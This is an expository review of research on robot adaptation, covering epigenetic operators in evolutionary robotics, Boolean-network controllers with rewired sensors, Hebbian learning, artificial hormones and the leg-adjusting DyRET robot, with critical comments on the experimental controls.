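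Sometimes two genes specified the same pin. In the control population, the second wire moved to the next free pin in the group, where it worked just as well. In the population with the operator, the second wire was lost and its thread ended. Suppose one gene connects the left light sensor to the right motor, and another connects the left proximity sensor to the same pin on that motor. The same genome produces a motor that responds to both light and obstacles without the operator, but only to light with it.

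Each robot had two minutes to collect as much light as it could in a 1.8 by 2.8 metre arena, with a lamp at one end and three barriers blocking the direct route. Both populations contained ten genomes and began with the same numbers of threads, between one and three per robot. The researchers stopped after seven generations because none of the robots could move any more.

Fitness fell significantly in both populations, and neither its level nor its rate of change differed significantly between them, so evolution was failing with or without the operator. The mating scheme probably contributed, because it gave even the least fit robots a chance to breed. The researchers chose it because they worried that a standard method might lose fit genomes from such a small population. Crossover could also cut a gene in two. In separate runs without selection, populations with the operator averaged 1.06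 threads per robot when crossover could happen anywhere, and 1.71 when it could happen only between genes.

The operator affected the wiring. The table gives the average number of threads per robot over seven generations. The runs without selection needed no trials because a program bred the genomes and worked out the wiring.

| | With the operator | Without the operator |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1.00 | 2.44 |
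| Selection for collecting light | 1.67 | 1.77 |

Without selection for working robots, the operator reduced the number of threads, as expected of a rule that can only remove them. Selection almost closed the gap between robots with and without the operator. Brawer and colleagues write in their summary that selection sped up the loss of working circuits in the population with the operator. That is hard to reconcile with these averages, in which robots with the operator had more threads under selection than without selection.

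Under selection, the population with the operator lost threads between the second and third generations, sooner than the control population, which lost them between the fourth and fifth. But there was only one population of each kind, with ten robots in each, so chance could easily produce such a difference. A decoding error had also cut threads short in five robots with the operator in the second generation, just before the drop. The researchers doubt that the error mattered much, because the runs without selection showed the same trend.

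The simulated version is stronger evidence. It had 30 runs with the operator and 30 without, each with a population of 50 genomes over 500 generations. (One sentence in the methods gives 50 generations, but the statistical analysis and plots cover 500.) Fitness rose in both conditions, but the operator made the best robots significantly less fit. The comparison was close to fair, because both conditions used the same kind of genome and the same number of trials. Brawer and colleagues expect the opposite result in a population that starts with too many threads, where the operator could remove wires that interfere with one another.

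Even with a better result, the experiment would not have shown online epigenetic adaptation in deployed robots, because the operator acted while the robots were being wired and the wiring then stayed fixed throughout each trial. Miras, Ferrante and Eiben (2020), in *Environmental regulation using Plasticoding for the evolution of robots*, also point out that the operator did not depend on the environment.

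### Errors in reading the genome

A later simulation from the same laboratory at Vassar College, *Embodied Computational Evolution* (2021), used random transcription errors as the operator. In transcription, a living cell copies a gene into RNA before using it, and the copy sometimes contains mistakes. In the simulation, each digit of the copy had a probability τ of changing, but the genome stayed intact, so a parent built from a faulty copy still passed on its original genome. Mutation changed the genome itself during reproduction, at a separate rate μ.

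Each genome had 18,000 digits from 0 to 3, which the program read in groups of three. Genes specified the spheres, joints, sensors, neurons and wires of a simple robot, and fitness was how far the robot ended from its starting point on a flat floor. At the highest error rate, 0.005 per digit, a group of three had a 1 − 0.995³ ≈ 1.5% chance of containing at least one error.

The researchers tested all 121 combinations of eleven values of τ and eleven of μ. For each combination, the same ten starting populations of 60 robots evolved for 100 generations, making 7.26 million robots in all. The fitter half of each generation reproduced.

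Reading errors can preserve variety because selection acts on the robot that the genome produces. Suppose a genome would normally rank 35th out of 60 and leave no offspring. A lucky error might raise its robot to 25th place and let the genome survive, while an unlucky error might eliminate a better genome. The researchers call these "masquerading genomes". The effect resembles the lucky scores that re-evaluation corrects in online evolution, but here the experimenters introduced the luck deliberately.

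Genetic variance was measured as the number of positions at which two genomes differed, summed over all 1,770 pairs in a population. By the last generation, higher rates of either kind of error had led to more genetic variance and lower average fitness. The table shows the strength of each effect on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1.

| | Effect on genetic variance | Effect on average fitness |
|---|---|---|
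| Transcription error | 0.021 | 0.295 |
| Mutation | 0.223 | 0.136 |

Transcription error affected variance only about a tenth as much as mutation did, but affected fitness about twice as much. It compared better at the lowest rates, where populations with transcription error had higher fitness and more variance than populations with the same rates of mutation. The conditions with no transcription error were a fair control because they used the same genomes and number of trials.

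Some of the fitness loss may have come from faulty copies in the last generation rather than from worse genomes. Rebuilding those robots without errors would show how much of the loss the errors caused. If most of the fitness came back, a designer could use the errors during evolution and switch them off in the finished robot.

Extra variety is most likely to help when conditions change, because a varied population is more likely to contain a genome that suits the new conditions. The researchers kept the environment constant, so they did not test this benefit. They cite an earlier study in which Adam Stanton added random noise to the neural-network weights of simulated four-legged robots and found higher fitness in a range of environments. They have not yet explained why noise helped his robots but harmed theirs.

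### Switching off parts of a program

Marks can also silence part of a genome. Tanev and Yuta (2008), in *Epigenetic programming*, used such marks in genetic programming and modelled them on changes to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. Each simulated agent had a body cell, whose marks could change during its life, and a germ cell, which carried its genome to the next generation. The body cell determined the agent's behaviour and therefore its fitness.

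A team of simulated predators had to catch their prey. Adding the marks roughly halved the computational effort that evolution needed. Tanev and Yuta give two reasons. Agents with similar genomes could behave differently, which gave selection more variation to act on, and silencing protected agents from damage by crossover. For example, crossover might insert instructions for driving backwards into a program that already worked well. A mark could switch those instructions off so the program still worked, and a later mark could switch them on where they were useful.

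*On the Effects of Epigenetic Programming on the Efficiency of Incremental Evolution* (Nishiwaki, Mukosaka and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to a simulated Khepera robot with a cleaning task. It used a Lamarckian version, in which offspring inherit changes made during a parent's life. The robots evolved faster and performed better than with ordinary genetic programming, but handling the switches took extra computing time.

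That extra computing might hardly matter on a physical robot, because a one-minute trial takes a minute however busy the processor is. Extra trials would matter much more. If the marks halve the number of programs evolution has to test, but the robot must try each program with two sets of marks, the number of trials stays the same. Both studies used ordinary genetic programming as the control, which has no switches to adjust, so the comparisons don't separate the effect of the epigenetic rule from the effect of having more to adjust.

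Álvarez Camacho describes a simpler method that La Cava and colleagues used to fit equations to data. Every instruction in a program has an on/off switch. The search changes some of the switches, runs the program again, and keeps the new settings only if the score is at least as good as before. This amounts to an update gate. La Cava and colleagues report that the method found solutions faster and kept the programs shorter. The gate works well for equations because the same equation always gets the same score on the same data. But a robot's score varies from trial to trial, so a harmful change could pass by luck unless the robot repeated the test.

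### Marks that follow rewards

Mukhlish, Page and Bain (2020) designed EpiLearn, a method for robot swarms, in *Reward-based epigenetic learning algorithm for a decentralised multi-agent system*. They had proposed the approach in *Evolutionary-learning framework* (2018) because robots in a swarm keep changing one another's environment, and they wanted the swarm to learn as well as evolve. In EpiLearn, rewards from the environment change epigenetic marks through a process modelled on methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA. The inheritance procedure for offspring includes these marks.

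In such a scheme, a genome might have one gene for following walls and another for driving towards light. If a robot finds several items while following walls, the program could strengthen the mark on the wall-following gene. A robot that received both the genome and the marks would then favour walls from the start. But the credit assignment problem also arises here, within a single genome. If the robot found the items only because another robot had cleared the rubble, the program would strengthen the mark on a gene that had little to do with the success.

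Mukhlish and colleagues tested EpiLearn on mathematical test functions, including some with many local optima and some that were deceptive, meaning that small improvements lead away from the best solution. Three switches, for example, might score 28 when all are off and 30 when all are on, but much less in any other combination. If a search starts with all three off and changes one at a time, the first change lowers the score, so the search rejects it. EpiLearn could handle such problems and did better than traditional evolutionary algorithms. Passing on the marks also worked better than ordinary crossover.

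These results only evaluate a search method, because a test function has no motors, collisions or noisy sensors. They also don't show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from the rewards. A useful control experiment would use the same rewards to adjust the controller's weights directly, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

Marks have an advantage when conditions change too quickly for evolution to keep up. Sousa and Costa's EpiAL model, which Álvarez Camacho also describes, simulated organisms much simpler than robots on a grid where temperature, light and food could change. The organisms could switch genes on or off in response, and their offspring could inherit some or all of the marks. Populations with marks could adjust to changes that populations without them struggled to survive.

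Robots that exchange genomes also need a rule for which marks to send. Yuen notes in *Epigenetic Crossover for Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms* that existing methods rely on genetic or cultural inheritance and make little use of other kinds. A separate layer of marks would give a designer more control over what robots share. In the Thymio experiments, healthy robots kept sending a damaged one controllers that didn't suit it. With marks, the damaged robot could accept a new genome but keep its own correction for the weak motor, and leave that correction out when it sent its genome to others. A mark that records a site condition, such as where the floor is slippery, would be worth sending to the whole group.

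### Networks that switch off their own genes

An artificial gene regulatory network can serve as a controller. Each "gene" holds a number that rises or falls at every step, depending on other genes' numbers. Some genes take in sensor readings, and others supply the output. In 2013 Turner and colleagues, whose work Álvarez Camacho summarises, added epigenetic switches that can take genes out of the network and later put them back, so the network can use different genes for different parts of a task. The switching happens while the controller is running, so artificial epigenetic networks are closer to online adaptation than Brawer and colleagues' wires.

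Turner and colleagues tested the network on Chirikov's standard map, a mathematical model of chaotic motion. At each step, a point with momentum p and angle θ moves according to

p′ = p + K sin θ
θ′ = θ + p′

where p′ and θ′ are the new values. When the constant K is large, two points that start almost together soon end up far apart. The network had to make the point follow particular paths, which may call for different responses in different regions of the map. Turner and colleagues report that the epigenetic switches improved its performance. They also saved computing, because the program doesn't have to update genes that are switched off. To show that the switching itself was responsible, the control would have to be an ordinary network with as many adjustable values.

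The task involved no robot. In a University of York thesis, Walter (2019) redesigned these networks to run on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits users can configure after manufacture. The new version uses reduced-precision integers, so it needs fewer resources. Walter suggests robot control as an application, since many robots can't carry a powerful computer. Further from robotics, Lacey (2022) lists a paper with Turner on using "artificial epigenetic molecules" to make deep neural networks more transparent.

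### One genome, two bodies

Miras and colleagues introduced Plasticoding, a method in which the environment directly determines which parts of its genome a robot uses. The genome is a set of rules for building a modular robot from a core, bricks, joints and touch sensors, along with the neural network that controls it. A program starts with the symbol for the core and makes three passes, replacing each symbol according to its rules. Each rule has a condition, such as "if the ground is inclined", which the robot checks with a motion sensor.

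Here is a simplified genome that leaves out the instructions for attaching the parts:

```
C → C B            always
B → B V            if the ground is level
B → B H            if the ground is inclined
```

C is the core, B a brick, V a vertical joint and H a horizontal joint. V and H have no rules in this example, so they stay as they are. The plan then grows as follows:

| Step | Level ground | Inclined ground |
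|---|---|---|
| Start | C | C |
| First rewrite | C B | C B |
| Second rewrite | C B B V | C B B H |
| Third rewrite | C B B V B V V | C B B H B H H |

The two robots have the same genome but different joints. In the full method, the conditions evolve along with the rules. If both conditions for a symbol are true, the program joins the two replacements, and if neither is true, it leaves the symbol unchanged.

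Miras and colleagues tested the method in simulation. Each robot spent 50 seconds on flat ground and then 50 seconds on a 5° slope, and had to travel as fast as possible in one direction, which was uphill on the slope. They compared Plasticoding with a baseline that built the same body for both conditions. They ran each method 20 times for 200 generations, with 100 new robots per generation.

On flat ground, the robots that evolved with Plasticoding were 58% faster than the baseline robots, a statistically significant difference. Plasticoding made no difference to speed on the slope. The baseline robots mostly rowed or dragged themselves along, which suits slopes and also works on flat ground. Plasticoding allowed robots to develop a different body for flat ground, where most of them rolled.

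The two methods had the same number of trials, but Plasticoding had a larger genome, with two rules for each type of module instead of the baseline's one. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from the extra rules. A fairer control would keep both rules but attach them to a signal unrelated to the ground. If Plasticoding still did better than this control, the advantage would have to come from responding to the slope.

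Robots do not inherit their parents' settings. Each robot senses the ground and works out which rules apply, which is safer if the next robot may start somewhere else. Miras and colleagues suggest inherited settings as future work. The designer also has to decide in advance which conditions the rules can refer to. In this experiment the only condition was whether the ground was inclined, so mud or a broken joint would not have triggered a change unless it also tilted the robot.

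A simulator can give a robot a new body between stretches of ground, but a physical robot would have to rebuild itself or wait for someone to do it. The same conditions could instead trigger a switch between two sets of controller weights, which a physical robot could make almost instantly without changing its body.

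## Adapting within one lifetime while the genome stays fixed

A robot can also adjust its controller step by step while it works, without changing its body or genome. Researchers have done this by reconnecting the robot's sensors, by letting connections in its neural network strengthen with use, and by adding artificial hormones that temporarily alter its behaviour.

### A random network with movable sensors

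A Boolean network is a set of nodes that are each either on (1) or off (0). Each node reads some of the others and looks up its next value in its own table. A node with three inputs has a table of 2³ = 8 entries, one for each combination of input values. All the nodes update at once, and loops between them let the network retain some information about earlier inputs. Stuart Kauffman introduced these networks in 1969 as a model of how genes switch one another on and off.

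Braccini and colleagues used a random Boolean network as a robot's controller and never changed it. The simulated robot had 24 proximity sensors and two wheels, and had to drive quickly around a square arena with a block in the middle. A sensor reading above 0.1 set one node to 1, and a lower reading set it to 0. Two other nodes turned the motors on and off. Adaptation changed only which nodes received the sensor readings:

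```
network = random, never altered
wiring  = 24 sensors assigned to 24 random nodes
best    = score of a 120-second trial with wiring

repeat until 14,400 seconds have passed:
    q         = random whole number from 1 to 6
    candidate = wiring with q sensors moved to other nodes
    score     = score of a 120-second trial with candidate
    if score > best:
        wiring = candidate
        best   = score
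```

The full period is four hours, enough for 120 trials. The score, averaged over each trial, was similar to the one for the Thymio robots' navigation task:

F = (1 − p_max) × (1 − |v_l − v_r|) × (v_l + v_r)/2

where p_max is the strongest proximity reading, from 0 to 1, and v_l and v_r are 1 if the left and right motors are on and 0 if they are off. If both motors are on and the strongest reading is 0.2, that step scores 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.8. If only one motor is on, the middle term is 1 − 1 = 0, so the step scores nothing, however far the robot is from a wall. The robot has to turn at the corners, so it can't score well all the time. If it drives straight for seven-eighths of a trial with a reading of 0.2, it averages 0.7, and the researchers regarded anything above that as good.

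### Between order and chaos

Suppose one node in the network takes a different value. On average, k other nodes read it, where k is the number of inputs per node, and each of them now looks up a different entry in its table. If each entry is 1 with probability b, two entries differ with probability 2b(1 − b). The change therefore spreads to an average of k × 2b(1 − b) nodes at the next step. If this number is below 1, disturbances tend to die out and the network is ordered. If it is above 1, they spread and the network is chaotic. The critical regime is the boundary, where the number equals 1 and so

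k = 1 / (2b(1 − b))

Braccini and colleagues used k = 3 and five values of b:

| b | Nodes changed at the next step | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.54 | Ordered |
| 0.21 or 0.79 | 1.00 | Critical |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | Chaotic |

A controller must respond to a wall without overreacting to every flicker in a sensor reading. Kauffman and others have long conjectured that critical systems balance these demands best.

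The researchers tested 1,000 random networks for each value of b, at sizes of 100 and 1,000 nodes. Among the 1,000-node networks, those with b = 0.21 scored significantly higher than all the others. Among the 100-node networks, they scored higher than all the others, but their lead over the chaotic networks was not significant. Networks with b = 0.79 are just as critical but did not do well. The researchers attribute this to the sensor coding, in which a 1 meant an obstacle. When they reversed the coding, the results reversed too. Performance therefore depended on whether a network's usual mix of 1s and 0s suited the coding, as well as on criticality.

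These comparisons used each robot's best score, which does not show how well it drove during the rest of the four hours. The robots also never retested their best wiring, so a lucky score could block later improvements.

### Harder tasks and broken connections

If a fixed network limits what a robot can do, changing the network itself should work better. *On the Criticality of Adaptive Boolean Network Robots* (Braccini, Roli and colleagues, 2022) tested this in simulation on three tasks: avoiding obstacles, staying in one half of an arena, and carrying virtual objects between two zones. After each 80-second trial, some robots moved two sensor connections and one motor connection, some changed 1% of the truth-table entries and 1% of the links between nodes, and some did both.

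Over 500 trials, critical networks took the top four places for average performance in every task, this time with both values of b. Rewiring alone came first in two tasks and was less than 0.1% behind the combined method in the other. Altering only the network reached the top four just once. Keeping the network fixed therefore cost the robots little or nothing, though a different mutation rate might have changed the order. The advantage of critical over ordered networks was less clear when the researchers compared only each robot's best score. (The text gives the size of the networks as 1,000 nodes, but the table of settings gives 100.)

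A later experiment weakens the case for critical networks. Braccini, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory–Motor Loop Adaptation in Boolean Network Robots*, let the controller change its effector connections instead of its sensor connections. The simulated robot was a 100-node network connected to a 50-node network representing its environment. The robot had to return three of its own nodes to normal activity after entering a new environment. With the best of three rewiring strategies, chaotic networks reduced the disturbance by an average of 31%, critical ones by 19%, and ordered ones not at all.

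In a larger test with 500 networks of each kind, the researchers selected the 266 critical networks that had improved. These reduced the disturbance by 38%, compared with 31% for all the chaotic networks. This comparison is unfair because it leaves out 173 critical networks that the new environment disturbed but that did not improve. Counting their improvement as zero lowers the average for critical networks to about 23%.

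Physical tests of this rewiring were still only planned in 2024. The 2024 paper describes the 2022 obstacle-avoidance and foraging experiments as using real robots, but the 2022 methods describe simulations. Boolean networks had controlled physical e-puck robots before, but those networks were designed offline. *Applications of Biological Cell Models in Robotics* (2017) describes an offline method in which a search program changed the tables of a 20-node network one entry at a time and kept each change unless it lowered the score.

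Rewiring may be most useful after a fault, since many of the robot's 24 sensors give overlapping information. *An Investigation of Graceful Degradation in Boolean Network Robots Subject to Online Adaptation* (Braccini, Baldini and Roli, 2024) argues that a robot can use this overlap by finding a wiring that suits the sensors that still work. *Fault Recovery Through Online Adaptation of Boolean Network Robots* (Baldini, Braccini and Roli, 2025) tested recovery from several kinds of fault in simulation. The robots alternated between trying a new wiring and using the best one so far. After 480 trials, the researchers slowed one or both motors to half speed or broke the links between some sensors and the controller, then allowed another 480 trials. In the obstacle-avoidance task, each trial lasted 150 seconds, so each half of the experiment represented 20 hours of driving.

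In that task, robots with broken sensor links soon regained much of their performance. They recovered more slowly when they had to drive towards a light, and those whose broken links sent random signals recovered very little unless only a few links had failed. Adapting the old wiring was faster than starting with random wiring, unlike in the Thymio navigation tests, where a badly matched controller slowed the robots down. However, the results include only robots that had learned the task before the fault, and only the trials in which they used their best wiring, which leaves out the half of their working time spent on experiments.

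With one slow motor, the score for avoiding obstacles went up. The formula included whether each motor was on but not how fast it turned, so a robot that curved around the arena scored as if it were driving straight. The faults also left the readings used for scoring intact. Baldini and colleagues acknowledge that if a sensor had failed, the robot might have misjudged which wirings worked.

### Connections that strengthen with use

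A neural network can also adapt by changing its weights as it runs. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to make the other fire. In an artificial network, the simplest version of this Hebbian rule is

Δw = η × x × y

where Δw is the change in the weight, x and y are the activities of the neurons at either end of the connection, and η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01 and the activities are 0.9 and 0.8, the weight rises by 0.0072. A stronger connection makes the second neuron more active, which strengthens the connection further. If activities are never negative, the rule can never weaken a connection, so practical versions need some way to limit the weights.

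The rule also has no information about whether a behaviour is useful. Around 2000, Dario Floreano and Joseba Urzelai dealt with this by evolving the rules. A robot's genome specified how its connections would change during its life, and selection favoured genomes whose rules led to useful behaviour. The robot had to turn on a light whenever the light went out, then stay under it. Baldini (2026) reports in *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots* that robots with changing weights performed much better than robots with fixed ones. The network switched between one behaviour for turning on the light and another for staying under it. Floreano and Urzelai also reported that when they moved these controllers from simulation to physical robots, the robots adapted within seconds.

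In 2008 Andrea Soltoggio and colleagues added modulatory neurons, which control how readily other neurons' connections change. Baldini reports that networks with these neurons did better in a T-shaped maze than networks with purely local rules. Elias Najarro and Sebastian Risi later evolved a separate rule for each connection and started the network with random weights, so a simulated four-legged robot had to organise its own controller in every run.

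### Changes that vanish after the task

In *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?*, Hammami, Barbulescu and colleagues (2025) evolved fixed weights for a simulated e-puck robot and added a Hebbian rule only after evolution had finished. The robot drove through a T-shaped maze and had to turn right at the junction if a light was on and left if it was off. Evolution ran for 30 generations with 50 genomes in unchanging conditions.

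During a run, each connection keeps a trace T, a fading record of how active its two neurons have been together. At every update, the new trace T′ and the change in the weight are

T′ = 0.95T + 0.05xy
Δw = N × max(0.2, F) × T′

where F is the robot's current fitness and N is a base learning rate. The trace prevents a single odd reading from changing the weight much. The program also keeps every weight between −2 and 2, and it restores the evolved weights after the task.

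If N is 0.002 and the trace is 1, a robot with a fitness of 0.9 changes the weight by 0.0018 per update. At a fitness of 0.1, the minimum of 0.2 applies and the change is 0.0004. The controller therefore changes fastest when the robot is doing well. This reinforces successful behaviour and limits erratic changes, but it slows adaptation when the robot most needs it, and low fitness doesn't reverse the changes that caused it.

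Baldini used the opposite principle in a simulated swarm that had to gather, spread out and gather again. Robots with low scores made larger random changes to their weights than robots with high scores. Performance rose steadily under this rule but mostly stagnated or fell when the size of the changes was fixed. This doesn't conflict with the Hebbian result, because a Hebbian rule strengthens whatever the network is doing, whereas random changes need to be larger when the current controller is poor.

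Hammami and colleagues tested their e-puck in dimmer light and with extra obstacles at the junction. For the obstacle tests, they counted left and right turns separately in the table.

| Test | Evolved weights alone | With Hebbian changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original bright light | Reached the goal | Failed |
| Light reduced to a tenth | Missed the goal | Reached the goal |
| Original maze | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
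| Two added obstacles | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Four added obstacles | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

In the obstacle tests, the robot succeeded in all six cases with Hebbian changes and in two of six without them. This is promising, but each case seems to have been run only once. The researchers also cite small differences in speed as evidence of adaptation. For example, the robot took 191.26 seconds for the left turn with four obstacles and 192.32 with none. On the right turn, however, it was about 4.5 seconds slower with four obstacles. Such differences could be due to chance in single runs.

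The bright-light failure shows the risk of adapting when nothing has changed. Many light sensors were active as the robot moved left, so the rule strengthened their connections until the robot got stuck near a wall. The researchers set the rate N to 0.002 for the light tests and 0.000015, about 133 times less, for the obstacle tests. A deployed robot would have to choose a suitable rate before knowing what had changed. Hammami and colleagues propose detecting changes in the surroundings and switching the Hebbian rule off when there are none.

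Half of the fitness score depends on the distance to the goal. A supervising program in the simulator can measure this distance exactly, but a physical robot in an unfamiliar building might not be able to.

### Artificial hormones

In animals, hormones can keep influencing behaviour long after the event that released them. An artificial hormone is a number that rises when a sensor detects a certain event and then decays slowly. The controller uses it to adjust speed, sensitivity or the choice between behaviours. A simple rule is

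h′ = d × h + r × s

where h is the current level, h′ is the next level, s is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, r is the amount released, and d is the fraction that remains after each update.

Suppose a collision raises a robot's "caution" hormone level, h, from 0 to 1, and the robot multiplies its normal speed by 1 − 0.5h. Its speed drops by half. If the program multiplies h by d = 0.99 ten times a second, the hormone falls to half its level in about seven seconds, and the robot is back to 75% of its normal speed. Frequent collisions in a cluttered room keep the hormone high and the robot slow (a real program would cap the level). The robot doesn't need a map of the room or a stored record of each collision to adjust its speed this way.

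In 2009 Jürgen Stradner, Heiko Hamann and colleagues implemented a controller of this kind, which they called an artificial homeostatic hormone system, on a physical robot. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its internal conditions, such as temperature, within a safe range. The implementation shows that a robot can run such a controller, but does not by itself show that the hormones help. Testing that would require comparing the controller with two altered versions, one in which the hormone level stays constant and one in which it follows the sensor immediately, without slow decay.

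Hormonal responses can also conflict. In Baldini's biological example, the heart already beats faster at high altitude to make up for the thin air, which leaves less in reserve for escaping a predator. In a robot, a low battery might trigger a hormone that reduces speed just as a nearby hazard triggers one that increases it. The designer then has to decide how to combine the two hormones' effects, and a rule that adds them could leave the robot moving at its ordinary speed near the hazard.

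### Expression or learning?

Braccini and colleagues argue that sensor rewiring is a form of phenotypic plasticity. They treat the Boolean network as the genome and the robot's behaviour as the phenotype, so the phenotype changes during the robot's life while the genome stays intact. They compare this to the development of an animal's senses.

The objection is that the robot finds its wiring by trial and error, which is closer to learning than to biological plasticity. In biological plasticity, an environmental cue often triggers a particular response, as a predator's scent does in water fleas. The rewired robot has no such response ready, so it makes random changes to its connections and keeps those that raise a score. The process could even count as evolution if the designer included the list of connections in the genome, since the robot would then be mutating its best genome so far and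 keeping the better version. The 2024 paper describes this kind of search as a special case of an evolutionary algorithm.

The experiments show that useful behaviours can come from one random network with different connections. They don't show that the process has much in common with how cells regulate genes, and none of these robots passes on epigenetic marks.

Hebbian change fits the ordinary meaning of learning more clearly, because experience alters the weights. Hammami and colleagues call the evolved genome the robot's memory and describe the Hebbian updates as its learning, although they also compare the updates to a reflex. They present their method as an example of the Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn affects which individuals survive and so influences later evolution. But their robot adapted only after evolution had finished, so its learning could not affect selection.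 Floreano and Urzelai's method is closer to the Baldwin effect, because the robots adapted during the trials that determined their fitness.

Hormones are the most like plasticity of the three mechanisms. An event triggers a response that the designer or evolution has already built in, and the response fades without the robot searching for a better one or learning anything. Biologists disagree about the terms, and Baldini notes that some reserve "phenotypic plasticity" for permanent changes. That definition would exclude a hormone's temporary effect but might include a lasting change in a robot's wiring.

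### Keeping a change or undoing it

Whether a robot should keep an adaptation depends on how long the cause lasts. If a lamp is off for an hour, a robot that restores its original weights after each task will be ready when the light returns. Restoring the weights also protects the evolved behaviour from gradual forgetting. But when a sensor has failed permanently, the robot loses its correction after every task and has to adapt again from the same starting point.

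A rewired robot keeps a wiring that suited the old conditions until another one beats its score. Baldini and colleagues found in preliminary tests that recovery failed when the robot kept only the highest score. Their robots therefore retested the best wiring, as in (1+1)-ONLINE, but averaged the new result with the old score instead of replacing it. Suppose a wiring with a score of 900 earns only 300 per trial after a fault. If old and new scores count equally, its recorded score falls to 600 after one retest and 450 after two. A new wiring that scores 500 can then replace it. Giving the old score more weight would protect a good wiring from one unlucky trial but delay recovery.

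In his swarm experiments, Baldini instead reduced the recorded score by 5% at a time unless the robot confirmed it. Fourteen reductions in a row would lower a score of 0.8 to about 0.39, so an old success cannot block new behaviours forever. In simulation, the robots gathered again after spreading out, but very slowly. Each experiment ran for 30,000 periods of 50 seconds, or more than 17 days of operation.

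Keeping changes can also improve a robot's performance over its whole life. In *On the Performance of Online Adaptation of Robots Controlled by Nanowire Networks*, Baldini, Roli and Braccini (2023) studied robots controlled by fixed networks of tiny wires. Robots that kept modifying the best solution they had found did better overall than robots that searched more freely, although the freer search made it easier to explore different behaviours.

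A robot could keep corrections for lasting faults and undo those for passing conditions. But a weak motor and a slippery floor can both make it drift to one side, and a short trial may not show which is the cause. The robot could briefly restore its original settings on a floor it knows is dry. If the drift returned, the motor would be the more likely cause, and the robot could keep the correction.

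## Changing the body as well as the controller

A robot can learn to walk with a weak motor, but shortening its legs might help more, since a motor can push harder through a short leg than through a long one. Most of the methods described so far do not change the robot's body. Plasticoding does, but only for simulated robots. On hardware, researchers have tried giving a robot adjustable parts, joining small robots into larger ones, and building new robots that inherit features from old ones.

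### Why bodies rarely change

Changing a robot's body, unlike changing its controller, requires extra motors, joints or spare parts, which add weight and can break. In *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* (Robohub, 2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield estimated that no more than five physical robots had evolved bodies. As far as he knew, each had evolved in simulation, and people had built only the fittest design, whose body then stayed fixed.

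Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, point out that very few robots can change their own shape during an experiment without a lot of human help, so online evolution has almost always worked on controllers. A Thymio robot tested 120 controllers in an hour, whereas testing 120 bodies would take 15 eight-hour days if a person needed an hour to assemble each one.

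### Legs that lengthen and shorten

DyRET (Dynamic Robot for Embodied Testing), a four-legged robot from the University of Oslo, avoids the assembly work. Small motors lengthen or shorten the upper and lower parts of its legs at about 1 mm per second. This is too slow to be useful within a step, so the robot sets its leg length before it walks. *Self-Modifying Morphology Experiments with DyRET* (Nygaard, Martin and colleagues, 2018) reports an early laboratory test that compared three combinations of gait and leg length at different motor voltages and found that an adaptable body performed better.

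Leg length works like a bicycle gear. If a straight leg of length L swings from the hip, the speed v of the foot and the force F it can exert are

v = ω × L
F = τ / L

where ω is the joint's speed of rotation and τ is its torque, or turning force. DyRET's legs could be 55 to 67 cm long in 2018. Its joint motors had a maximum torque of 7.3 newton metres at 14.8 volts and 6.0 at 12 volts. By this simple calculation, the foot of the longest leg can push with 7.3/0.67 ≈ 10.9 newtons at the higher voltage but only 9.0 at the lower one. Shortening the leg fully restores the force to 6.0/0.55 ≈ 10.9 newtons. However, the foot then moves about a third more slowly than the longest leg did at the higher voltage.

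Nygaard and colleagues tested whether evolution would find an adjustment like this. They evolved the robot separately at each voltage, because a draining battery or worn gears could weaken a working robot in a similar way. The genome contained ten numbers, eight for the gait and two for the lengths of the upper and lower legs. The program scored speed and stability separately and favoured gaits that no other gait beat on both scores. Each voltage had three runs of 64 trials, or 192 trials of up to a minute each.

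The robots evolved at 14.8 volts used 50% of the adjustable leg length on average, while those evolved at 12 volts used 35%. The fastest reached about 9 metres per minute at the higher voltage and just over 6 at the lower. The two groups performed about equally well at low and moderate speeds. The shorter legs only partly fit the gear explanation, because the upper legs were generally longer at the lower voltage.

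The researchers also took five gaits that had evolved at 14.8 volts and tested each one ten times at both voltages, without further evolution.

| Speed at 14.8 V (m/min) | Speed at 12 V (m/min) | Change in speed | Change in stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.64 | −1.9% | +8.2% |
| 2.80 | 2.62 | −6.5% | +6.4% |
| 5.54 | 4.54 | −18.0% | −12.8% |
| 7.15 | 4.60 | −35.7% | −14.9% |
| 8.96 | 5.59 | −37.6% | −16.7% |

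Performance dropped most for the fast gaits, so a slower, steadier gait may be better for a robot whose battery is likely to run low. The old gait still reached 5.59 metres per minute in the last row, so evolving again at 12 volts seems to have added little to the top speed. The experiment doesn't show how much the change in leg length contributed, because the researchers did not evolve gaits at 12 volts with leg length fixed.

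This evolution took place on hardware, but it was offline adaptation, as Nygaard and colleagues call it. A cable connected the robot to a computer, cameras in the laboratory measured its speed, and a person had to step in every one to five minutes.

Two years later, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues changed the floor instead of the voltage (*Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution*, 2020). They evolved 18 parameters, including the two leg lengths, on two different carpets. Each run had 256 trials of about 30 seconds, or roughly two hours. Both the legs and the gaits differed significantly between the two carpets. When the team tested the evolved robots on two new carpets, the robots performed better on the one more like the carpet they had evolved on.

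After every trial, an operator moved the robot back to the start. The operator could repeat or discard a trial if something unexpected happened, such as the operator tripping. A deployed robot would have to include such accidents in its scores.

### Choosing a leg length outdoors

In 2021, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues reported in *Real-world Embodied AI Through a Morphologically Adaptive Quadruped Robot* that DyRET had changed the lengths of its legs while walking outside. The robot chose among 25 combinations of leg lengths using measurements the researchers had collected beforehand, and it added new measurements as it walked. A fixed rule adjusted the gait to suit the legs, and this stage did not use evolution.

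The aim was to save energy. The researchers measured this with the cost of transport,

COT = E / (m × g × d)

where E is the energy used, m the robot's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and d the distance walked. To build the model, they had the robot walk with every combination of leg lengths on concrete, sand and gravel, five times for 15 seconds each. That came to about 90 minutes of walking over two days.

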